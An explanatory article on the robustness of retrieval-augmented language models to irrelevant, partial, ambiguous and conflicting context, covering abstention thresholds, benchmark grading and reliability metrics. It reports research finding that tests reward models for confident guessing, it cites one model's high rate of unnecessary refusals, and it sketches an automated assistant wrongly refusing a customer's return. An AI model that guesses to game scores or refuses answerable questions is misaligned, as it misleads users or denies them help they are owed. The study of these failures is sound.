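# Robustness of language models to noisy, conflicting and incomplete retrieved context

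## What is retrieved context, and how does it go wrong?

A language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time by estimating which piece is likely to come next. When asked a question, many AI assistants first search the web, a company's files or a database, paste what they find into the model's input (the prompt), and have the model answer from it. The pasted text is called retrieved context, and the technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

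Retrieved documents are often imperfect. Some are irrelevant to the question, some leave out a detail needed to answer it, some are out of date or false, and some may contradict each other. Robustness here means the degree to which a system still behaves acceptably as its context gets worse. It is one part of reliability, which is how dependably a system behaves acceptably across all the inputs and repeated runs it encounters in use.

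### Memory and documents

A language model can answer many questions without any documents. Training adjusts the model's parameters to fit a large body of text, and much of that text's factual content can then be recovered from them. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, or loosely the model's memory. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, illustrate how it forms with Google's T5, which was trained to fill gaps in sentences such as "President Franklin ___ born ___ January 1882". Filling these gaps well requires parameters that link Roosevelt to his date of birth. After further training on questions and answers, the model can give the year in reply to a plain question, with no accompanying text. The paper calls this closed-book question answering, by analogy with an exam taken from memory, whereas a system with a search engine is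 more like a student taking an open-book exam.

Roberts and colleagues acknowledged several weaknesses of the closed-book approach. Training doesn't guarantee that a model learns a particular fact, nobody can directly update or delete a fact afterwards, and the model's answers don't indicate where they came from. The model also lacks any information newer than its training text. If a shop changes its returns rule in September, a model that finished training in June won't contain the new rule.

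*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) gave RAG its name and its basic form, in which a language model draws on a searchable store of text as well as its parameters. The paper's store held Wikipedia as of December 2018, split into 21 million passages of 100 words each. If the store is replaced with a newer one, the system can answer from newer facts without retraining. However, the model keeps its parametric knowledge and processes the passages with the same parameters that hold it. The basic design has no rule for which source prevails when the two differ.

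### From question to answer, step by step

Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a system to reflect common industry practice and catalogued the errors at each stage. Before a user asks anything, software cuts the documents into passages, or chunks, short enough to search and to paste into the prompt. A badly placed cut can cause errors that no later step can detect. In one example, a user asks what platform a travel company introduced in April 2019. The retrieved passage starts one sentence too late, just after the words "online booking platform", and the model replies that the documents do not specify the platform. In another, the passage that explains why the Philippines has so many typhoons refers only to "the country", so the search gives it a low score because the name is in a different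 passage. Longer passages avoid such cuts but mix several topics, so the useful sentence is surrounded by unrelated ones.

Next an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The small embedding model that Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used produces 384 numbers per passage. When a question comes in, the system makes a vector of that too and compares it with the stored ones, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

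$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

where *q* is the question's vector and *d* the passage's. A value near 1 means that the two point in almost the same direction. Take vectors of only two numbers, invented for the purpose. Let a question about returning a laptop be (0.8, 0.6), a passage on returning "devices" (0.5, 0.9), and a passage on the laptop warranty (0.9, 0.5). The returns passage scores about 0.91 and the warranty about 0.99. The warranty comes out on top, and it is no use to the customer. A passage of this kind, close to the question and no help in answering it, is a hard negative.

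The system then sorts the passages by score, keeps the best *k* and discards the rest, including any that just missed the cutoff. Lewis and colleagues trained theirs with five or ten. Leung and colleagues describe a question about the finances of two companies for which every top passage concerned only one of them. Lists and totals are especially vulnerable. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a test built on company documents, notes that a single missing document makes a count wrong. Similarity is also a poor guide to whether a page is still in force. The old and new versions of a policy share most of their words, so their vectors lie close together, and if the system retrieves only the old one, it reports a superseded rule as fact. Cosine similarity doesn't measure truth either, so the system can repeat a false page in the same way.

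Many systems add a reranker, another model that re-sorts the shortlisted passages by their relevance to the question. It can move a good passage down the list as well as up. The remaining passages must then fit within the prompt's limited length. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) lists as a separate failure the case where the search finds the right document but its text is dropped before it reaches the model.

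Last, the model writes an answer, and it can make mistakes even when it has the best available passages. In one example from Leung and colleagues, the model was asked how much a company raised in December 2018 and replied that the company had raised nothing. The passages covered 2018 but did not mention fundraising. The model had turned missing information into a statement of fact. This is an unsupported claim, meaning that the evidence in the prompt does not support it, whether or not it is true.

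Newer assistants also call tools, such as an order database or a live web search, which bring more mundane faults. *LayerRAG-Bench* (Shams, 2026) lists a stale index, a tool that returns nothing, a tool that times out halfway, a refused permission, and material from the wrong session. In one of its cases, the right answer is 45 days, but the system answers 30, a figure it takes from a retrieved document that belongs to a different session.

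### Five kinds of imperfect context

A prompt contains little information about how it was assembled. A search timeout, a badly split document and a passage ranked just below the cutoff can all leave the same information missing. It therefore helps to classify the resulting problems by how the retrieved text relates to the question, to what the model learned in training, and to the other retrieved text.

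Suppose a customer asks the online assistant of a large electronics chain, "How long do I have to return my laptop?" The current rule gives her 30 days from delivery, up from 21 under the previous rule. Ideally, the search returns the one passage she needs: "You may return a laptop within 30 days of delivery." The table shows what the search might return instead. The ambiguous case assumes that the chain has a separate rule for laptops bought in its stores.

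| Kind of context | What is in the prompt | Where the difficulty lies |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | "Every laptop carries a 24-month warranty against manufacturing faults." | It links a laptop with a length of time, but the wrong one. |
| Partial | "You may return most goods within 60 days of delivery. Shorter periods apply to the electronics in Schedule B." | Schedule B is not in the prompt, and "60 days" looks like an answer. |
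| Ambiguous | "Laptops from our shops: you have 14 days from purchase." / "Laptops from our website: you have 30 days from delivery." | The customer has not mentioned where she bought hers. |
| Contradicting memory | "You may return a laptop within 30 days of delivery." | The model's training text included the old page, with 21 days. |
| Contradicting each other | "Returns policy: you may return a laptop within 30 days of delivery." / "Help page: you may return a laptop within 21 days of delivery." | At most one can be in force, and neither passage carries a date. |

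Writers often use "noise" for all of this, but here it means only irrelevant context, which is text with no information that bears on the answer. The 60-day passage is not noise, because the customer can learn from it that her period may be shorter than the usual one and where to look.

The ambiguous case and the last one each have two passages that give different numbers. In the ambiguous case, 14 and 30 days are both correct, for different customers, and asking the customer "Did you buy it online?" is enough to tell which applies. Asking her doesn't help to choose between 30 and 21 days, which takes a date or some reason to trust the policy page over the help page. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) argues that ambiguity, misinformation and noise need different handling, and that the remedies can work against one another. A system that always picks one number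 will drop a valid answer in the ambiguous case, but if it always reports every number, it will pass on the outdated 21-day rule. The ambiguity can also be in the document. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about which country Ali lives in and a text that says he lives in Paris, which might be the one in France or the one in Texas. The ambiguity is resolved if the text also mentions him taking the train to Marseille.

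The memory conflict is the only problem case whose passage is word for word the same as in the good case. Nothing in the prompt reveals a problem, and for a model that never saw the old page there isn't one. According to *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), information that has changed since training is a common cause of these conflicts. In such cases the document is right and the memory is wrong. The reverse can also happen, as when the search returns a forum post promising 90 days and the model has learned the correct 30. A survey by Xu and colleagues, summarised in *MillStone* (2025), includes another type, conflict within memory, where a model gives different answers when a question is reworded. This can happen without any document, so it is not one of the five.

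Real prompts mix these kinds, and the list omits context that is wrong but contradicts nothing. This happens when the search returns only the old 21-day page and the model has no memory of the shop. The context still answers the question, and it even counts as sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition, because it contains enough for a definite, plausible answer.

### Why the same question can get different answers

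"Real-world stochasticity" means that these systems behave differently from one occasion to the next. The term covers two separate things, and the customer with the laptop could run into either.

The retrieved context may change from one request to the next. When she asks on Monday, the 30-day passage is ranked fourth. By Tuesday the chain has re-indexed its site, two pages about a laptop sale outrank the returns policy, and with *k* set to five, the passage is no longer retrieved. If she instead writes "Can I still send this computer back?", the question produces a different vector and so a different ranking. Databases also time out, and files change while their addresses stay the same. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026), a test of RAG pipelines, includes archived copies of its source documents for this reason.

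The model's answer may also change while the prompt stays identical to the last character. At each step the model computes a score for every token (a word or part of one) in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores *z* into probabilities,

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

and usually draws one token at random according to them. *T*, the temperature, sets how strongly the draw favours the top score. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-service agent with four possible next tokens, which stand for looking up the order, escalating the case, asking for clarification and denying the request. With scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 0.64, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.02. So the same message leads to a lookup a little under two times in three, and about one time in fifty to a denial. At a temperature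 of 0.5 the lookup's share rises to 0.87.

Setting the temperature to zero, which in practice means always taking the top-scoring token, does not quite eliminate this variation, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes to 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 comes to 1. A server processes users' requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order of its additions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies this as the largest source of the variation. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token scores highest when two nearly tie, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes, and every later token builds on that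 choice.

Engineers can make the random draw repeatable by fixing its starting point, the seed, but Hydari and Iqbal note that this doesn't stop web pages from changing. Freezing the documents still leaves the draw random unless the seed is also fixed. A single wrong answer could come from the draw or from the documents.

The harm a wrong answer does depends on whether someone can check it before it is acted on. If the assistant tells the customer "21 days" and links to the page, she can open it, notice that it looks old, and ring the shop. But if the assistant processes returns by itself, it retrieves the old page on day 25, refuses the return, closes the request and writes "outside return period" in her record. When she complains, the search retrieves that note, which then supports a second refusal. Hydari and Iqbal describe the general form of this loop, in which software turns the model's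 text into an action and the result of the action goes into the next prompt. An automatic check that each answer agrees with its source would pass both refusals, because each matches the document retrieved for it. Shams makes the same observation about faithful summaries of superseded policies. To catch the error, a person or another check has to verify that the page is still in force.

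## What should a model do when its evidence is imperfect?

An acceptable reply to the laptop customer depends on how much the passages in the prompt support and whether the shop wants its assistant to go beyond them. Test designers have to determine both before they score a model. Otherwise, one test will require a refusal where another requires an answer.

### Sufficient context

To describe how much a context supports, Joren and colleagues define sufficient context. Their definition applies to a question *Q* and a context *C*, with no answer supplied:

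$$(Q,C)\ \text{is sufficient}\iff\text{there is an } A' \text{ that is a plausible answer to } Q \text{ given } C$$

"Plausible" mainly means that the answer is of the right kind. If someone asks where a person was born, *A′* must be a place, but it can be the wrong one.

Entailment is an older and closely related idea. A context entails an answer to a question if it supports that particular answer, whereas it is sufficient if it supports any answer, which need not be specified in advance. A context that entails a given answer is therefore sufficient, but a sufficient context may not entail that answer. Suppose two people share a name, and a test's answer key refers to one of them while the retrieved page describes the other. The page is sufficient but doesn't entail the answer in the key. A deployed system has no answer key, so it can only use a check that works without one.

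When a question takes several steps, the model may combine facts from the context, but it may not invent the link between them. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish where Bob was born. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

For an ambiguous question, Joren and colleagues count a context as sufficient only if it can resolve the ambiguity and then answer the resolved question. Their example is "What sport does Mia play?", with a context that mentions a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. They count this context as sufficient because it holds an answer for either Mia, but the example fits their own rule badly, since nothing in the context shows which Mia the person meant. The same problem arises with the laptop rules for shop and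 website purchases, where a model can give the period for each case but has no basis for giving a single number.

When the text itself is ambiguous, as with Ali's Paris, the context is sufficient only if it also contains information that distinguishes between the candidate answers.

### Two hard cases

A context can be sufficient and false, as when the search returns only the old 21-day page. Joren and colleagues allow this so that a system can use the label before anyone knows the correct answer. The label therefore shows only whether the model had enough information to answer, and the answer may still be wrong.

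Contradictory pages are harder to classify. Suppose the prompt contains the policy page with 30 days and the help page with 21, both undated. The formal definition requires only one plausible answer, and this context gives two, so it seems sufficient. But in their informal description, Joren and colleagues write that a context may be insufficient if its information is "incomplete, inconclusive, or contradictory". Their rule for ambiguous text also suggests that this context is insufficient, although they wrote it for cases like Ali's, where extra detail shows which reading is meant.

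The conflict goes away if the definition requires a *definite* plausible answer, and "sufficient" has that stricter meaning here. Two undated pages that give different periods are then insufficient. They would be sufficient if one had a later date or a note that it replaces the other.

### A model as the rater

Labelling thousands of contexts by hand is slow, so Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, to label them. They prompted it to write out the questions it would have to settle, including any hidden assumptions and arithmetic, answer each one, and then output 1 for sufficient context or 0 for insufficient. The prompt includes one worked example.

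On 115 cases labelled by people, the rater agreed with the labels 93.0% of the time, or 87.0% without the worked example. A crude check for whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the text reached 80.9%, but it requires the answer key. Joren and colleagues chose difficult cases, but with only 115 of them, the rater's eight disagreements are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 87% to 96%.

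The rater's instructions also don't mention contradictions, so its label for the two return periods depends on how Gemini interprets the task. FLAMe, a cheaper rater in the same paper, fails more predictably. It processes long contexts in chunks of 1,600 tokens, and the whole context counts as sufficient if any one chunk does. If the policy page and the help page land in different chunks, each counts as sufficient by itself and FLAMe misses the contradiction.

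The choice of label can change what a study concludes. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) compares labels based on what the retrieved passages contain with labels based on a list of passages that assessors had marked as relevant. Such lists are incomplete, so a search that finds a good passage missing from the list is labelled a failure. With one search method and the list-based labels, all three models appeared to refuse *less* often after a failed search than when they had the right passage. The content-based labels showed no significant difference, though each comparison had only 17 to 30 insufficient contexts.

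### Documents only, or the truth?

A sufficiency label doesn't determine what the model should do with its parametric knowledge. Researchers hold two different ideals.

On the stricter view, the model should state only what the documents support. Leung and colleagues grade this way. In one case, a model fills a gap with a calculation based on financial knowledge from its training, and they count that as an error because it should have acknowledged that it lacked the information. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of how models use retrieved evidence, justifies this view on the grounds that users expect replies based on that evidence. This is a strong argument for the laptop customer, who can open the cited page and hold the shop to it. Nobody can look up where a remembered figure came from, and it may well be the 21 days from the old page. However, a model that follows the stricter view will repeat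 false information from any page that the search returns.

Joren and colleagues start from the other ideal, in which the model uses both the documents and its memory to find the true answer. It should answer correctly if together they contain enough information, and otherwise abstain or ask for more. They found that strong models of 2024 correctly answered 35–62% of questions with insufficient context, and refusing all such questions would lose those answers. For example, one question asks which role the star of the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The context lists actresses but not their roles in the series, and a model can supply the missing role from memory. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky, however, since a guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, and a reader can't tell a lucky guess from a remembered fact.

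Whether a reply is right depends on the question and the instructions. Suppose the search returns only the forum post that promises 90 days, but the model has learned that the correct figure is 30. "90 days" correctly answers "What does this post promise?" but not "How long do I have?" Similarly, naming the actress's role from memory helps someone who just wants to know it, but breaks the instruction "Answer only from the passages below".

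A test can implicitly favor one ideal of model behavior. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, a 2026 study of small models, replaces the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and treats abstention as the correct response. By Joren and colleagues' definition, the altered passage is still sufficient, and a model instructed to follow the documents would be complying if it repeated the false answer. To detect the error, the model needs another source of information. Two of the study's five methods provide one by also asking the model the question without documents, for comparison.

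If neither the user nor the shop has chosen between the ideals, the model can distinguish what it retrieved from what it remembers by answering, "The pages I found don't give a return period for laptops. I recall 21 days, but that may be out of date." The customer gets the remembered figure and a reason to check it. If the model has been told to use only the documents, it should leave out the second sentence of that answer.

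### Acceptable replies

The table applies both ideals to the question "How long do I have to return my laptop?" In the right-hand column, "confident" means the model's chance of being right is high enough to justify an answer. The next part explains how high that chance must be.

| Kind of context | Acceptable if only the documents count | Acceptable if memory counts too |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant: only the warranty passage | Abstain. | Answer from memory if confident, and make clear that no document supports it. Otherwise abstain. |
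| Partial: 60 days for most goods, Schedule B missing | Answer in part: most goods have 60 days, some electronics have less, and Schedule B lists them. | The same, plus the remembered period for laptops if confident. |
| Ambiguous: 14 days for shop purchases, 30 for online ones | Ask where she bought it, or give both periods with their conditions. | The same, unless earlier conversation shows where she bought it. |
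| Contradicting memory: page with 30 days, memory of 21 | Answer: 30 days. | Answer 30 days, unless there is good reason to distrust the page. |
| Contradicting each other: 30 days and 21 days, no dates | Report the disagreement and name both pages. | The same, and add which is more likely if memory gives a reason. |
| False, with nothing to contradict it: only the old 21-day page | Answer 21 days and name the page. | The same. |

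In the last row, the model's behaviour is acceptable even though the outcome is wrong. The model cannot detect the error, so the fault lies with the search or with the shop's files. Naming the page at least gives the customer a way to find the mistake.

Published tests are often stricter than the table. Leung and colleagues call for abstention when a question is ambiguous, as does a prompt in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), which groups ambiguous questions with unanswerable ones and ones that rest on a false premise. But a bare refusal doesn't help the customer, and she could answer "Did you buy it online?" in a few seconds. *LIT-RAGBench* treats abstention as correct when the evidence is contradictory. A model that reports both periods also avoids choosing between them, and it gives her information she can use at the shop.

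Refusing to answer when the evidence is sufficient is also an error. Claude Sonnet 4 did notably well on the abstention questions in *LIT-RAGBench*, but it also had the highest rate of these unnecessary refusals, at 0.259.

Partial answers need finer grading than a yes-or-no label. If the customer asks how long she has and who pays the postage, and the passages cover only the first question, the model should answer that one and decline to guess about the postage. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) grades replies part by part because abstention can be required for one part of a question and wrong for another.

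### How sure is sure enough?

Much research on abstention concerns questions that a model should decline to answer because they are unanswerable, unsupported or too vague. *I-CALM* (2026) distinguishes these from questions that have a right answer, which the model may or may not be able to give. For the latter, the model has to weigh its chance of being right against the harm of being wrong.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *c* points, and abstaining scores 0. If the model's probability of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is

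$$p\cdot 1-(1-p)\,c$$

Answering beats abstaining only if this is above zero. Multiplying out gives *p* + *pc* > *c*, and so

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses three, then *c* = 3 and the threshold is 75%. A model with an 80% chance of being right would score an average of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points by answering. With a 70% chance, the average would be 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so it should abstain. The threshold is 50% when *c* = 1 and 90% when *c* = 9. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits this kind of rule to a 1970 paper by Chow.

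Whether an answer counts as right depends on which ideal applies. Suppose the model is 99% sure that the old page gives 21 days, but only 60% sure that the rule is still in force. With *c* = 3, it should answer "21 days" if its job is to report what the page says, but it should not present 21 days as a plain fact if its job is to state the current rule.

The harm from a wrong answer also depends on whether the assistant overstates or understates the refund period. If it tells the customer she has 60 days when she has 30, she may lose her refund. If it tells her 21, she only hurries unnecessarily. A single value of *c* can't reflect that difference, so a shop might reasonably require more certainty before its assistant quotes a long period than a short one.

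A model can also give a partial answer instead of abstaining. If a partial answer is worth *v* points, a full answer must score more than *v* on average, rather than more than zero, to be the better choice. This raises the confidence the model needs for a full answer to (*c* + *v*)/(1 + *c*), which increases with the value of the partial answer. With *c* = 3 and *v* = 0.2, the threshold is 80%.

### Why tests reward guessing

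Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". This sets *c*, and therefore the threshold, to zero, so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models still produce confident falsehoods partly because tests reward guessing. Developers train models to do well on these tests and choose between them by their scores, so models keep guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive, because a guess still scores better than a refusal whenever the search fails to settle the question.

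Whether guessing raises a model's score can depend on how the test is graded. Suppose a model taking a 100-question test is certain of 60 answers and has a one-in-four chance on each of the other 40. If wrong answers simply earn nothing, its expected score is 70 if it guesses on all 40 and 60 if it abstains. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the expected score from guessing falls to 60 + 10 − 90 = −20, while abstaining still earns 60.

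*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that training models to reason by rewarding only correct answers often makes their confidence a worse guide to their accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. (Their 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for a 75% confidence threshold, but its formula gives 3.) They tested this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) with four leading models of late 2025 and 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading with no stated penalty, the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55.

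Without the safeguard, all four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, each scored below the zero that a model would get by refusing every question.

Xing, quoted in Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, raises a commercial objection. He accepts that weighing uncertainty may be worthwhile in critical business operations, but argues that ordinary users want confident answers to everything. If he is right, developers would still have a reason to build models that guess, even if every benchmark changed its grading. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question.

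Moon's experiments suggest that a model may not apply the rule even when the prompt spells it out. He tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at a stated threshold of 75%. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points, whereas a model that followed the rule would not have abstained less. Even when Moon supplied the probability that an answer was correct, the models' choices barely changed with the threshold. These models are far smaller than the four that Kalai and colleagues tested, which did respond to the penalty. Still, the jump to 91% came from the wording of the prompt, so a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model is abstaining based on how likely it is to be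 right.

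## How can robustness be measured?

In engineering, reliability is a probability. For a system that answers questions from documents, it is the chance of an acceptable reply when the question, the retrieved context and the model's own random draw all vary as they do in use. Let *P*(*q*, *c*) be the share of requests in which question *q* arrives with context *c*, and let *s*(*q*, *c*) be the probability that the model's reply to that pair is acceptable. Then

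$$R=\sum_{q,c}P(q,c)\,s(q,c)$$

Robustness concerns only how well *s* holds up when *c* gets worse and *q* stays the same. If a shop improves its search engine, its assistant becomes more reliable because bad contexts become rarer, but the model is no more robust than before.

### Reliability depends on use

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) explains that the formula comes from conventional software engineering, where engineers call *P* the operational profile. A conventional program with fixed settings usually gives the same output for the same input, so *s* is either 0 or 1 and the uncertainty is about which inputs will arrive. A language model's output is drawn at random, so *s* can also take any value between 0 and 1.

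Weighting by use matters because some faults hardly ever cause a failure. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once every 5,000 years on average. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, whereas fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Similarly, a passage that always misleads the model does little damage if the search almost never returns it.

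*R* is the probability of an acceptable reply on a single task, so a customer who asks many questions has a higher chance of meeting at least one failure than *R* alone implies. One definition that Zhao cites, from the HIP-LLM framework, accounts for this by using the probability of no failures over a stated number of tasks. If the tasks are independent draws from the profile, that probability is *R* raised to the power of the number of tasks. With *R* at 98%, the chance of 20 acceptable replies in a row is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

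The number means little until someone decides which replies are acceptable. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. They count abstention as reliable behavior when the system's reasoning is incomplete or unsupported, so *s* should include justified refusals as well as right answers.

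Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, doubt that the classical definition is ready for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Researchers haven't agreed on what counts as an agent's failure, agents meet tasks that nobody listed in advance, and the web pages and tools around them keep changing. The paper instead measures four dimensions of reliability:

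- consistency, or whether repeated runs turn out the same
- robustness, or whether performance holds up under changed conditions
- predictability, or whether the system's stated confidence matches its success
- safety, or how often the system breaks its rules and how much harm results

The classical definition is more practical for an assistant that answers questions about one shop, because the shop can count the questions in its own logs and check a sample of the retrieved passages.

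### The mix of contexts

Testers cannot estimate *s* for every pair of question and context, so they can instead sort contexts by kind, measure the share of acceptable replies for each kind, and weight each share by how often that kind occurs. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Clean | Conflicting | Partial | Overall, 90/5/5 mix | Overall, 50/25/25 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% | 70% | 92% | 80% |
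| Model B | 90% | 80% | 80% | 89% | 85% |

Model A is more reliable than model B when 90% of the contexts are clean, but less reliable when only half are. If conflicting and partial contexts are equally common, B is more reliable once they together exceed 25% of contexts. A shop with one clear returns page should therefore choose A, but one with years of contradictory help pages may be better off with B.

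Tests often contain more hard cases than daily use does, because they are designed to expose weaknesses. On a test with 100 contexts of each kind, A would score 75% and B about 83%, which would mislead the shop with the tidy page. Zhao describes correcting for this by testing the difficult cases as often as necessary, then weighting the results by how often each case occurs in use. With weights of 90, 5 and 5, the scores return to 92% and 89%. Earlier, *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) also combined evidence of robustness with the operational profile.

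Reweighting requires the tester to know the mix of contexts, and it can make the result imprecise. In this example, clean contexts have 90% of the weight but make up only a third of the test. If the two models are tested on separate sets of questions, the standard error of A's three-point lead is about 3.4 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

A model can get a perfect score on a test and still be unreliable. A model that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all of 100 independent tests, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Ten rewordings of the same question provide less evidence than ten unrelated questions, because the model may fail on all the rewordings for the same reason.

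### Answers can change while accuracy stays the same

The simplest measure of robustness compares accuracy under altered conditions with accuracy at baseline:

$$\text{ratio}=\min\!\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{altered}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{baseline}}},\,1\right)$$

Robustness can be measured by dividing a system's accuracy under changed conditions by its accuracy under normal conditions, and capping the ratio at 1. A system whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% has a ratio of 0.75. The cap stops a gain under one kind of change from offsetting a loss under another when the ratios are averaged. Rabanser and colleagues calculate this ratio for tool failures, reformatted data and reworded instructions, and the same formula works for altered passages.

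The ratio doesn't reflect how good the system was to begin with. It is 0.9 for a fall from 90% to 81% and also for a fall from 40% to 36%.

The ratio can also rank models wrongly if it counts only correct answers. If the tester removes the one passage that a question depends on, a model that properly abstains has zero accuracy, while a model that guesses keeps part of its score and appears more robust. When an altered context calls for a refusal or a partial answer, the ratio should count acceptable replies instead.

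A further weakness is that gains and losses cancel. *Adaptive Guidance for Retrieval-Augmented Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) sorts questions into four groups, according to whether a model answers correctly without retrieval and whether it does so with retrieval. The difference in accuracy depends only on how many more questions the model gains than loses. The same sorting works for clean and altered contexts. Take ten questions, eight of which a model answers correctly with clean context:

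| Number of questions | With clean context | With altered context | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Right | Right | 0 |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | −1 |
| 2 | Wrong | Right | +1 |

Accuracy is 80% in both conditions and the ratio is 1, yet four of the ten answers have changed.

To measure such changes, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, start from the change on each question. If *s*<sub>*i*0</sub> is the model's probability of answering question *i* correctly at baseline, and *s*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the same probability with the *j*-th of *M* added contexts, the change is

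$$\Delta_i=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}s_{ij}-s_{i0}$$

Instability (INS) is the average size of the change over all *N* questions, ignoring its direction:

$$\text{INS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|$$

Worst-tail degradation (WTD) is the average loss among the worst-affected *K*% of questions. If those are *m* questions, and Δ<sub>(1)</sub> is the largest loss, Δ<sub>(2)</sub> the next largest and so on, then

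$$\text{WTD}_K=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\Delta_{(\ell)}$$

In the ten-question example, INS is (2 + 2)/10, or 40%. The worst fifth is the two questions the model lost completely, so WTD is 100%. Over the worst half, WTD would be 40%, because that half includes three questions that didn't change. Interpreting a WTD figure therefore requires knowing its *K*, which Zhang and colleagues set at 10.

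INS doesn't distinguish harmful changes from beneficial ones. If all four changed answers had gone from right to wrong, INS would still be 40%, but accuracy would have fallen from 80% to 40%. WTD measures only the losses, but a model that starts with few right answers can look stable because it has few to lose.

INS can also miss some instability, because the formula averages over contexts before taking the absolute value. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time at baseline, always with five of the added contexts, and never with the other five. The average change is zero, so the question adds nothing to INS, even though whether the answer is correct now depends entirely on which context the model receives.

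Zhang and colleagues use both measures for added text unrelated to the question, where any change is undesirable. They find that many recent models keep nearly the same accuracy while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. With other alterations, the user may need the answer to change, as when a tester adds the missing Schedule B to the laptop customer's prompt.

### Separating the effect of context from chance

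The ten-question example assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Models often don't, and INS then counts random variation as an effect of the context. For example, a model might answer a question correctly half the time, whatever the context. If a tester runs the question 20 times with clean context and 20 times with altered context, the two success rates will differ by an average of 12.5 percentage points by chance alone. Testing more such questions won't remove this error, because absolute differences can't cancel out.

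Random variation also inflates WTD, because the worst-affected questions in an experiment include some on which the model did badly by chance, as well as some that the context really harmed.

Zhang and colleagues estimate how much of each measure is due to chance. They ask each question 20 times without added text, as a baseline, and twice with each of ten irrelevant contexts. To simulate experiments in which the context has no effect, they draw both the "before" and the "after" replies at random from the 20 baseline runs. The average INS over 1,000 simulations is the noise floor, which they subtract from the observed INS. They correct WTD in the same way. For GPT-5.5 on a set of short factual questions, subtracting the noise floor of 3.7 points reduced INS from 6.1 to 2.4.

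As a check on WTD, the runs are also split in two. One half is used to pick the worst-affected questions and the other to measure the loss. A question that looked bad only by chance in the first half is no more likely than usual to look bad in the second. This repetition takes a lot of computation, because testing one model on 500 questions at 40 replies per question requires 20,000 replies.

Variation between identical runs is also a reliability problem in its own right, since two customers with the same question may get different answers. Rabanser and colleagues measure it with outcome consistency. If *p*<sub>*t*</sub> is the share of runs in which the system succeeds at task *t*, and there are *T* tasks, then

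$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2$$

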